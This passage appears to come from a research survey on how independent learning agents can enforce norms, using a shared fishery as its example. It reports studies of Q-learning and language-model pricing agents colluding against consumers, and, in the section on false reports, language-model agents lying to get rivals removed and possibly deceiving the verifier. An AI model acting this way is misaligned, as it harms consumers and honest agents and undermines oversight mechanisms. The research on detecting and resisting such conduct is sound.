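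V-learning comes close to what isolated agents would need, but it makes two assumptions they may not satisfy. It assumes that all agents see the same state, and that after training they receive a shared random seed to coordinate on which of their past policies to replay. The first assumption fails, for example, when a fisher knows only its own catch and not the fish stock. Jin and colleagues explicitly leave aside the case in which each agent sees only part of the state.

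The algorithm wouldn't necessarily lead the fishers to comply either. If the state contains no evidence of past conduct, they cannot make their behaviour depend on whether anyone has cheated, and they learn to overfish. If the state includes such evidence, such as last round's catches, the game may have some equilibria in which the fishers comply under threat of punishment and others in which everyone ignores the evidence and overfishes. Any of these equilibria satisfies the guarantee. The algorithm also doesn't classify anyone's behaviour as compliance or violation. When fisher 2 begins to cheat, fisher 1's estimate V falls, just as it would if the fish had moved elsewhere.

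### What independent learning cannot guarantee

V-learning finds an equilibrium by combining the policies it used during training. If the agents' behaviour during training already had low regret, they would not need a shared seed. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, show that an algorithm cannot be expected to give every agent low regret when all of them run it independently. They measure regret against a set of policies that includes those that respond to the whole history of an episode.

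They prove three negative results:

- With two players whose policies depend only on the current state, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, which is the usual standard for a practical algorithm.
- With three players, the same is true even if their policies can depend on history.
- If the m players don't know the game at the start, they need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with m, however much computing power they have.

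The two results about computing time rely on standard but unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. All three hold even if one central program controls every player during training. The proof shows that one could use a low-regret sequence of policies to find an approximate equilibrium of an arbitrary one-round game, a task that computer scientists believe is intractable.

A 2022 algorithm achieves low regret compared with policies that depend only on the current state. But that comparison excludes the policies that matter most for enforcement, such as punishing a partner that cheated earlier or cheating only after a long period of good behaviour. The hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't show that a simple game like the fishery is hard to learn.

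Partial views also make planning harder, even for agents that share a goal and know exactly how their environment works. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for two or more such agents over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete. It is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. The corresponding problem for one agent with a partial view is PSPACE-complete, which is generally thought to be easier.

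The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. If two fishers each act for ten rounds and get a yes-or-no alarm between rounds, each must plan for 1,023 possible histories. With two actions to choose from, each has about 10³⁰⁸ possible policies. A single planner does not have to compare them all, because it can base its action on an estimate of the hidden state. Garrido-Merchán attributes the jump in difficulty with multiple agents to their lack of a shared estimate when their histories differ.

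If the agents make all their observations public, the problem becomes equivalent to planning for a single agent. But merely giving them a way to communicate may not help. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems it studied. One likely reason for the difference is that when messages are limited or reduce the agents' reward, the agents still have to decide what to report and when.

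*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) gives a more encouraging result. If agents share enough information, and their observations reveal enough about the state, they can learn with computation and data that grow only slightly faster than a polynomial. The paper leaves open whether a fully decentralised algorithm could match this, or whether these requirements must grow exponentially with the number of agents.

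### Sellers that learned to restrict output

Experiments on pricing give the best evidence that independent learners can do better than these theorems guarantee. A cartel's agreement to sell less is a norm in the same sense as a fishing quota, even though it harms consumers.

*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) simulates two sellers in a version of Green and Porter's market. Each chooses how much to sell, from 70 to 105 units in steps of 2.5. The market price is a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus the total amount sold. Production costs nothing. If the sellers compete, each sells 100 units at an average price of 100 and earns 10,000 on average. If they restrict output to maximize their joint profit, each sells 75 units at an average price of 150 and earns 11,250.

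Each seller sees only the previous market price before choosing its output. It uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of long-run profit for each of the 555 combinations of previous price and own output. After each period, it moves one of these estimates 15% of the way towards the profit it has just earned plus its discounted estimate of future profit. It chooses its output at random almost all the time at first, but only about 5% of the time after 750,000 periods. Each of the 1,000 sessions ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

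The sellers ended up with 76% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have given them. If both sold the same amount, each would have sold about 87 units at an average price of about 126. To separate the effect of hidden actions from that of random demand, Calzolari and colleagues also ran versions in which sellers saw each other's output or demand was constant. The table gives the share of the extra profit that sellers obtained.

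| | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers see each other's output | 84% | 80% |
| Sellers see only the price | 90% | 76% |

With larger swings in demand, sellers that saw only the price still obtained 72%. Three sellers obtained 73% and four obtained 67%.

The sellers' strategies resembled the price wars in Green and Porter's theory. When the researchers forced one seller to raise its output for a period, the other responded by selling more, and both then gradually returned to their previous output. Low demand also set off price wars. The sellers remembered only one period, so they couldn't keep track of how long a punishment had lasted and end it after a fixed time. Instead, they learned to respond to a low price with a punishment that was, on average, smaller than the one before.

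Suppose two sellers normally sell 87.5 units each at an average price of 125, and each sells 0.3 extra units for every 1 the last price was below 125. If one seller sells 10 extra units, the price falls by 10, so each sells 3 extra in the next period. The price is then 6 below normal, so each sells 1.8 extra, then about 1.1, and so on. The seller that cheated gains 275 in the first period but loses about 357 over later periods, using the experiment's discount factor of 0.95 per period.

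These sellers had better evidence than the fishers do. Both sellers got the same price, which was the public signal, so a seller that knew only its own output and profit could have calculated it by dividing profit by output. Two fishers with independent luck cannot calculate a shared signal from their catches. Calzolari and colleagues also estimate that a seller that knew its own output would be unsure of its rival's at only about a third of the possible prices. The experiment shows what agents can learn when their own records contain a shared and fairly informative signal, and its results do not extend to purely private evidence.

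### Did the sellers learn to punish?

High prices don't prove that sellers deter one another. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which threats keep prices high, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms fail to discover that undercutting would pay. Non-stationarity can cause spurious collusion. If two learners' estimation errors rise and fall together, both may keep prices high without any punishment.

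Much of the dispute is about how agents explore. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that Q-learning sellers do not collude if they keep exploring enough, and finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) respond to earlier critics. They argue that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies, and that the critics studied a different, mechanical kind of exploration.

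The main evidence for learned threats comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, who studied sellers that could see each other's prices. When one seller cut its price, the other retaliated for a while and then returned to cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, then stopped all learning and tested the resulting strategies. Prices had settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

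They found the same retaliation. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006. But four further tests count against the idea that this retaliation deters cheating:

- **A price rise set off the same response.** In 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price when the researchers forced a seller to raise its own.
- **Almost any disturbance would have faded.** In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point.
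- **Cheating paid.** The one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had reported. But the best possible deviation against the same rival raised profits by 17.5% on average, and in all but one pair at least one seller could gain by deviating.
- **The behaviour belonged to the pair.** When the researchers matched sellers from different training runs, the rise in prices above the competitive level shrank by 80%.

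The price-rise test is the weakest of these on its own, since an equilibrium strategy may punish any departure from the agreed path, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge. The finding that cheating was profitable is much more damaging. Testing one deviation reveals little about the others. In the example with a response of 0.3 units, expanding by 10 units is unprofitable, but a seller that expands by only 2.5 units gains 87.5 at once and loses about 84.5 later. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion survived because the sellers never tried the profitable deviations.

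For norm enforcement, this means that such compliance is reliable only until an agent looks for a better strategy, and a defector trained against these sellers would find one. The sellers also failed to respond to real threats. When a scripted opponent punished forever after the first price cut, they still undercut it and incurred the punishment. They had enough memory to do better, because the researchers could write working punishment rules into the same tables by hand.

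The audit measures gains against a rival that has stopped learning, and one that was still learning might adapt. It also covers sellers that see each other's prices, so its figures don't carry over directly to sellers that see only the market price. But the behaviour of sellers that see each other's prices was partly specific to the pair too. When Calzolari and colleagues matched them with new partners, their share of the extra profit fell from 75% to about 40%. When they kept learning, it rose above 60% again within a few thousand periods.

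Other researchers still treat threats as the cause of high prices. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes adding a penalty to each agent's learning rule to stop agents from settling into equilibria that depend on threats. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, such a penalty might leave many high prices in place, because threats were not sustaining them.

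### Pricing by language models

Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that competitors may be able to exploit these sellers. Language models can set prices without such training. *Institutional AI* describes earlier work in which firms run by language models with a memory of past rounds divided up markets without communicating directly.

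In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sellers run by DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. Each seller saw its own price, sales and profit, but didn't know how demand depended on prices. The researchers varied each seller's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and its information by limiting how much of its rival's price history it could see.

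| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price history | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |

The effects of patience and information fit the theory of repeated games. A short-sighted seller has little reason to avoid a price war, and a seller with poor information can't reliably tell when to start one. The patient sellers' written reasoning also stressed avoiding price wars. But Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify how the sellers collude, and the written reasoning may not show what determined a price. The sellers were also not strictly independent learners, because they were language models, whose training data includes textbooks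 on competition and cartels.

The result for unequal information is the most relevant to agents that cannot observe one another. A seller with little access to its rival's price history still saw its own sales, which depend on the rival's price. But it did not know how demand worked, so it could not calculate that price from its sales, and the sales seem to have been a poor substitute for seeing the price.

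## Reports, paid monitoring and public records of sanctions

Agents that learn too little from their own records can create shared evidence by inspecting one another, reporting violations or keeping a public record of punishments. But inspection takes effort, and agents may lie in their reports.

### Who pays for enforcement

Suppose ten fishers share the lake, and any of them can prevent one violation by inspecting a neighbour's boat, which uses fuel worth 0.5 fish. As before, a violation gives the violator 1 extra fish, and the other nine lose about 0.22 each, or 2 in total. Preventing it saves the group 1 fish overall, twice the value of the fuel. But the inspector uses fuel worth 0.5 fish and saves only 0.22, so nobody inspects.

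This is second-order free-riding, the problem the boycott also faced. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) describes the means of punishment as a public good that free-riders can exploit, like a forest or grazing land. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) adds that punishers risk retaliation, which gives learning agents another reason to leave punishment to others.

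Enforcement can also weaken after it succeeds. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) points out that if everyone complies, an agent that would punish a violation behaves exactly like one that wouldn't. Both do equally well, so the share of punishers can fall by chance until breaking the norm is advantageous again.

A group can make free-riders visible by collecting the cost of enforcement in advance. Each of the ten fishers could pay 0.05 a round into an inspection fund, and everyone would see who hadn't paid, even in a round without violations. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) finds that such a fund lasts only if it also punishes non-contributors heavily enough to stop them from spreading.

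### Paying agents to find violations

A system can also pay whoever finds a violation. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a website where agents post content under rules such as a ban on copyrighted images. An agent pays one token to post and earns tokens by finding violations in other agents' posts. Tokens have no value of their own, but an agent without any cannot post. An agent gains a utility of 1 from publishing a post and loses α, which is less than 1, when it checks one.

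Suppose first that a fraction b of posts break the rules without the posters knowing. The reward for finding a violation is 1/b tokens, so a monitor earns one token per check on average. With b = 0.2, the reward is five tokens. If α = 0.1, a monitor gives up 0.1 on average for each token, which lets it submit a post later. That post is worth 0.8 on average, because monitors discard one post in five. A patient agent that is short of tokens is therefore willing to check.

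If the system has too few tokens, agents often cannot post, and if it has too many, nobody needs to earn more by monitoring. Alechina and colleagues keep the total constant by having agents pay one another. An agent that posts gives its token to a randomly chosen agent that has room for it, and a randomly chosen agent with at least 1/b tokens pays the reward.

In one strategy, each agent volunteers to monitor whenever it has fewer than k tokens. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, there is a value of k at which no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. Monitors then check every post and catch every violation. In another equilibrium, nobody ever monitors, everyone can post unchecked, and no agent has a reason to start monitoring.

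### Why deliberate violations cannot disappear

Now suppose agents choose whether to break the rules, and a bad post is worth κ to its poster if it gets through, where κ is greater than 1. Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium has complete enforcement:

1. Suppose monitors catch every bad post. A bad post then earns nothing and a good one earns 1, so no agent submits a bad post.
2. Monitors earn tokens only by finding bad posts. With none to find, checking costs effort and earns nothing, so monitors claim to have checked posts without doing so.
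3. If nobody really checks, a bad post earns κ, which is more than 1, so agents start to submit bad posts. This contradicts the first step.

Suppose a bad post that goes unchecked earns κ times as much as a good one. The system can keep violations rare by checking a random share 1 − 1/κ of posts, chosen after agents submit them. If κ = 4, it checks 75%. A bad post then goes unchecked a quarter of the time and earns ¼ × 4 = 1 on average, the same as a good post, so agents gain nothing by violating the norm.

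Monitors still need some violations to find. The designer therefore picks a tolerated share of bad posts, β*, and sets the reward at 1/β* tokens. With β* = 1%, a monitor earns 100 tokens for each bad post it finds, or one token per check on average. If the share of bad posts found so far, β, moves away from β*, the system changes the share of posts it checks to 1 − β*/(βκ). For κ = 4 and β* = 1%, this gives:

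| Bad posts so far | Share of posts checked | Average value of a bad post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 2 |
| 1% | 75% | 1 |
| 2% | 87.5% | 0.5 |

A good post is always worth 1, so agents gain from violating the norm when violations are rare and lose from it when violations are common. In equilibrium, 1% of posts are violations. A quarter of those go unchecked, so 0.25% of all posts are published violations.

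The adjustment also protects against a poor estimate of κ. If the designer assumes a bad post is worth 4 when it is really worth 5, agents become indifferent when the system checks 80% of posts, which happens when 1.25% of posts are bad. But the rule averages over the whole past, so it reacts slowly. Agents that all respond to the same incentive at once could overshoot the target in both directions.

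Alechina and colleagues simulated the token economy with 1,000 agents, an average of two tokens each and k = 5. Even from a very uneven start, the distribution of tokens came close to the predicted one within about five rounds per agent. The simulations show that the economy is stable when agents follow the strategy, but they do not show that learning agents would discover that strategy.

The scheme doesn't need fines, which are hard to collect from agents that can leave and return under a new name. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent that has run out gains nothing by rejoining. Random selection also makes it pointless for two agents to conspire, with one posting violations for the other to find, because the pair is as likely to pay the reward as to receive it.

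For this system to work, each post must carry a signature that identifies its author, and anyone must be able to verify a monitor's evidence of a violation with almost no effort. Agents must also keep public accounts of everyone's tokens and the violations found so far. A single malicious agent could still stop the basic system by lying about these accounts. Known methods for reaching agreement in computer networks prevent this if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or a larger share if messages are cryptographically signed.

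The lake would meet these conditions only if fishers had to land their catch at a dock where another fisher could weigh it before sale. Many rules also require more judgement than a quota does. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach to communities such as Wikipedia, where members can reasonably disagree about borderline cases. It combines tokens with peer prediction, a family of methods that reward a report according to how it compares with other agents' reports. An action then counts as a violation if most of the community would consider it one.

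### Learning a norm from public sanctions

The token system enforces rules written in advance, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues studied agents that have no written rules and learn what their group punishes. Whenever one agent is close enough to punish another, every agent receives a record of who the two were, what the potential punisher had just seen and whether it punished the other.

Each agent uses these records to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability that the group would punish the behaviour in a given image. The agent also receives an extra reward when it decides to punish:

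- a bonus if its classifier puts the probability at 50% or more;
- a penalty, twice as large as the bonus in the main experiments, if the classifier puts it lower.

The design adds nothing to an agent's reward when the agent doesn't punish. It deals with second-order free-riding through the bonus, which gives each agent a personal reason to enforce the group's norm.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In the first, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting only one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each would rather leave it to others. In the second game, agents must clean up one of two kinds of pollution for apples to grow,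 and cleaning both equally is useless.

Agents can punish each other with a short-range beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

In 20 runs of the berry game, agents with classifiers made one colour cover more than half the field on average and collected more reward than agents without them. In ten runs of the cleaning game, they settled on one kind of pollution and also collected more reward. They punished about as often as agents without classifiers in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from whom they punished.

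But the agents learn to enforce whatever they happen to punish early in training, whether or not it is useful. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. The method can spread a norm that most of the group already punishes, but it doesn't steer the group toward the particular rule a designer wants, such as a quota. The agents' developers also have to supply the bonus, and a developer who cared only about an agent's own earnings could remove it.

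When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell, a problem similar to the drift among punishers. The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after a fixed time. One possible explanation is that once violations became rare, the classifiers had too few examples of them to keep recognizing them. Another is that agents kept punishing cooperators through random exploration, and the classifiers learned to label cooperation as a violation. The experiments don't show which was responsible.

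The method relies on two kinds of public information, the record of sanctions and visible evidence of past conduct. When each classifier learned only from sanctions its own agent had seen, the group still did better than agents without classifiers, but not as well as with the full record. Each agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and agents that have been eating usually turn grey. A fishing boat shows no such sign when it exceeds a quota, so a classifier trained on what fishers see of each other would have little evidence to learn from.

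### Pointless rules as practice

Agents also need practice to punish well. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* tests whether adding a pointless rule can give them that practice. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12 learners, collect berries of 24 types for 1,000 steps. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one type is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry it eats is worth only 1 point.

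An agent that uses its punishing beam loses 20 points, and its target loses 35. In some versions of the game, eating certain berries is taboo, and the environment changes a violator's colour so that others can recognise it. An agent that punishes a marked violator receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. It loses 20 if it hits an unmarked agent, so punishing raises its score on average only if it hits a violator more than 57% of the time.

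The researchers compared three versions:

| Taboo | What agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | They never learned to avoid the poison |
| Poisonous berry | They learned to punish violators, then to avoid the berry |
| Poisonous berry and one harmless berry | They avoided the poison better and punished more accurately |

The taboo on the poisonous berry helps because punishment comes much sooner than the poison's effect. The taboo on the harmless berry, the silly rule, doubles the number of forbidden berries, so agents with both taboos broke more rules at first. Later in training, they ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with only one taboo. Some populations with one taboo also relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, but no population with two taboos did.

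*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) explains that the extra rule gives agents more chances to learn how to enforce rules in general. An earlier experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which *Silly rules* builds on, found a different benefit. When a group enforces harmless rules, its members can see more often whether it can still enforce the important ones.

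The benefit to the group was temporary. Each correct punishment reduces the group's total reward by 20 points, and each mistaken one by 55, so an additional rule raises total reward only if it prevents a lot of poisoning. The researchers divided training into ten periods and, after correcting for multiple comparisons, found a clear gain in total reward only in the third and fourth. The gain tended to be larger with more agents, more types of berry or a slower poison, though not consistently.

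However, the environment handles the hardest parts of enforcement for these agents. It detects every violation without error, marks the violator for everyone nearby to see, and rewards whoever punishes it. The experiment shows that agents can learn to carry out sanctions under these conditions. Fishers that see only their own catches would have neither the mark nor the reward.

### Can a newcomer learn the rules?

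Public sanctions can teach a norm only to agents that can learn from them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *NormGym*. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, where the other agents follow a hidden rule. It sees the complete state, everyone's actions and every sanction, shown as a red cross on the violator.

The benchmark's 50 rules are arbitrary, so a model cannot rely on social conventions it learned in training. Some rules forbid entering certain areas, for example, and others require a queue with a particular shape. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. After that, its description of the rule can no longer change, and the researchers test whether it can complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

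| Newcomer | Tasks completed with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Four smaller open models | 0% to 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol does much better when it is told the rule, so most of its difficulty is in discovering the rule. The human figure covers 25 of the rules and uses the best performance on each, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but doesn't measure how well a typical person would do.

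The models learned the rule mostly from being punished themselves. Their descriptions of it improved most after they had violated it, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they watched agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move near members of another group. It kept this belief after watching other agents make 173 such moves without being sanctioned, and revised it only after it was sanctioned itself.

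Publishing sanctions may therefore not deter a newcomer until it has broken the rule at least once. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on choosing permitted actions and judging other agents' behaviour. This raised its success on new rules from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

Sanctions can also discourage useful behaviour. A conventional reinforcement learner completed every task when the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions. With the penalties, it completed only 10.7% of the tasks, even after a million training steps on each rule.

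NormGym is easier than most real communities in that every sanction is correct, immediate and visible to everyone, and the rule never changes.

### Reputations for punishers

A public record can also discourage enforcement if, as in the experiments on partner selection, it makes punishment look like a new violation. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, model reputation rules that can take the reason into account. One agent, the donor, decides whether to help another, and observers then give the donor a good or bad reputation. Two of the rules are:

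| What the donor does | Image Score | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Helps an agent with a good reputation | Good | Good |
| Refuses to help an agent with a good reputation | Bad | Bad |
| Helps an agent with a bad reputation | Good | Bad |
| Refuses to help an agent with a bad reputation | Bad | Good |

Under Image Score, an agent damages its own reputation by shunning a violator. Under Stern Judging, shunning a violator does not harm an agent's reputation, but continuing to help one does, so second-order free-riders are also punished.

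However, Stern Judging works well only if observers agree on who deserves a bad reputation. If fisher 1 considers fisher 2 a violator but fisher 3 doesn't, fisher 3 will condemn fisher 1 for refusing to help fisher 2. In the model, agents reduce such disagreements through gossip, copying one another's opinions. About 37% of the original disagreement remains after an average of one copy per agent, and about 5% remains after three.

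Pires and colleagues let a central learning agent choose the reputation rule for a whole population after seeing a limited sample of interactions. Their preliminary results suggest that the agent chooses better when it sees more interactions. This requires an authority that can set the rule for everyone, as well as visible actions and largely shared reputations.

### Agents that file false reports

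The work described so far used honest evidence, but Ye and Steinhardt studied what happens when agents can lie about one another. Their language model agents compete in three simulations: marketing products on social media, answering users' requests as rival chatbots, and fishing a shared lake. Each agent knows the rules and can report others for breaking them.

Half the agents in each simulation were non-compliant. In one set of experiments, Ye and Steinhardt created these agents by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In others, they used prompts with instructions ranging from winning at all costs to using false reports as a weapon.

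Under the simplest mechanism, any report removes the accused agent for the rest of the run. With the fine-tuned agents, this mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot simulations. The bad agents in those simulations filed many false reports, although nobody had trained them to.

The fine-tuned agents' reports in the fishery were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this is because accurate reporting served the agents' interests. A fisher benefits most from removing whoever takes the most fish, so even a selfish fisher has a reason to report the right agent. A marketing agent, by contrast, gains users when any rival disappears, honest or not. When the researchers instead told agents to win at all costs, false reports became so common in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

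Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations after the same kind of fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning data led to more false reports. Raising the number of agents from 16 to 64 had no significant effect.

### Weighing reports by reputation

Ye and Steinhardt tried four ways to make reporting harder to abuse. In the first, called Checked, a small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. Lying carries no penalty, so liars can keep trying. Backfire also removes any agent whose report the model rejects, but it treats an honest mistake as harshly as a lie.

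The other two mechanisms keep a reputation for each reporter. In RepVote, an agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has reputation

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. The mechanism adds up the reputations of the agents who report someone, and the verifier checks the accused only once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough, but agents with poor reputations must report repeatedly or have others report the same agent.

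An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true and false reports. EscRepVote prevents this by making each false report count more than the last:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how much more a false report counts than a true one. With k = 3, one false report lowers a new agent's reputation from 0.67 to 0.33, and a second lowers it to 0.17. The next table shows the reputation of an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports. The middle row uses a fixed penalty three times as large as the credit for a true report.

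| | 1 of each | 10 of each | 100 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Fixed triple penalty | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| EscRepVote, k = 3 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing the share of bad agents it removed with the share of good agents it removed over 15 rounds. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher scores are better. The table gives the scores for the fine-tuned agents and for agents told to abuse reports.

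| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishing, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
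| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings tested, and its lowest score was 1.77. In eight of them, it used less computation for verification than Checked did. Backfire is better against agents that lie constantly, because their false reports quickly get them removed. But it can do worse than random removal when good agents also make mistakes, as it did with the fine-tuned chatbots.

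EscRepVote's penalties grow without limit, so they eventually ruin the reputations of honest reporters who make occasional mistakes, though 15 rounds are too short to show this. If 5% of an honest agent's reports turn out to be wrong and k = 3, its reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. Even one early mistake takes six confirmed reports to repair. A system that runs for a long time would need to forgive old errors, much as ostracism works better when violators can return.

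The scores also measure only which agents a mechanism removes, not whether the threat of removal leads any of them to comply. Reputation determines which accusations the verifier examines, but removals and losses of reputation still depend on the verifier's findings. Ye and Steinhardt note that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive the verifier directly, which their experiments don't cover.

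All four mechanisms therefore need a platform that can read the accused agent's recent actions and keep a record of who reported whom. Agents must also see enough of one another's behavior to report accurately. The fishers in these simulations see everyone's harvests, and rival chatbots see both answers to a request. Marketing agents see only the most popular posts from the previous round, so a misleading post that few users like may escape notice.

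Even honest agents would struggle to keep a good reputation if they saw only their own rewards. In the earlier example of a test based on catches, half of the accused fishers were innocent. After ten reports, a fisher that honestly reported everyone who failed this test would have about five reports confirmed and five rejected. EscRepVote with k = 3 would then give it a reputation of 0.13, the same as an agent that had lied in half its reports.

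## Auditing or constraining one agent at a time

An outside inspector may be able to enforce a fishing quota even when fishers see only their own catches and so cannot reliably report on one another. The inspector can weigh a boat's catch, read its logbook or fit a device that stops it from landing more than its quota. These methods deal with one agent at a time, so no agent has to see, judge or punish another, but somebody outside the group must have access to each agent and authority over it.

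### Random audits and fines

Suppose a harbour inspector audits each fisher in a randomly chosen fraction a of rounds. In an audit, the inspector convicts a violator with probability d and wrongly convicts a compliant fisher with probability f. A convicted fisher pays a fine F, and violating earns g more than complying.

1. A fisher that complies loses afF a round on average to wrongful fines.
2. A fisher that violates gains g and loses adF on average.
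3. Violating is therefore worse than complying if a(d − f)F > g.

Suppose g is 1, the inspector audits 5% of rounds, and audits convict 80% of violators and 2% of compliant fishers. Then 0.05 × 0.78 × F must exceed 1, so the fine F must be at least about 25.6 fish, which is more than two and a half rounds' catch. If a fisher can pay at most 10 fish, the inspector has to audit about 13% of rounds.

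This condition does not depend on the other fishers, so when it holds, complying is the better choice whatever they do and however many there are. This is true even for a fisher that cares only about the present round, as long as any fine for violating would be due immediately. Joint punishment based on a noisy signal has none of these advantages.

The loss to wrongful fines is about 0.026 fish a round, given by the earlier formula for the loss from joint punishment, g/(L − 1), with a likelihood ratio of L = 0.8/0.02 = 40. However, a fine passes the fish to someone else, while fish lost to joint punishment benefit nobody.

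If the fines deter everyone, every fisher that pays one is innocent. Among 100 compliant fishers, the inspector wrongly fines one about every ten rounds, but it has to keep auditing and fining or the threat disappears. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) studies an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders the monitor catches. Suppose there are 1,000 fishers and audits make no mistakes. An inspector that audits 20% of them while 5% cheat catches ten, and so does one that audits 2% while half of them cheat. The paper shows that when several levels of monitoring give the same count, the authority can get only the lowest of them from the monitor. It also finds that a heavier punishment can weaken deterrence.

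An inspector could try to save effort by using past results to choose its targets, but those choices determine what it learns next. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) analyses this loop and finds that past data become worthless if the inspector considers only immediate results.

### How learners respond to audits

The condition for deterrence compares averages that a learning agent has to discover for itself. In *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2015), agents start without knowing how likely violations are to be detected, and learn this through reinforcement learning.

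Agents learn more slowly when fines are rare and heavy. Suppose the inspector audits 5% of rounds and fines violators 50 fish. A violator averages 9 fish per round and a compliant fisher 9.95, but the fines add so much variation that a fisher needs about 660 rounds of each behaviour before the gap is twice its standard error. Auditing half of all rounds and fining 5 fish gives the same averages but cuts this to about 250 rounds of each, though the inspector has to audit ten times as often.

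A learner that forgets quickly can behave quite differently. Ignoring luck in the catch, a fisher with a learning rate of 0.15 and facing a fine of 25.6 can violate for 25 rounds on average before it pays, and until then violating looks better than complying. The fine then cuts its estimate for violating from 11 to about 7.2. If it then violates only through random exploration, in 2.5% of rounds, it needs nine unpunished violations to raise the estimate above 10 again. That takes about 360 rounds, so it complies most of the time.

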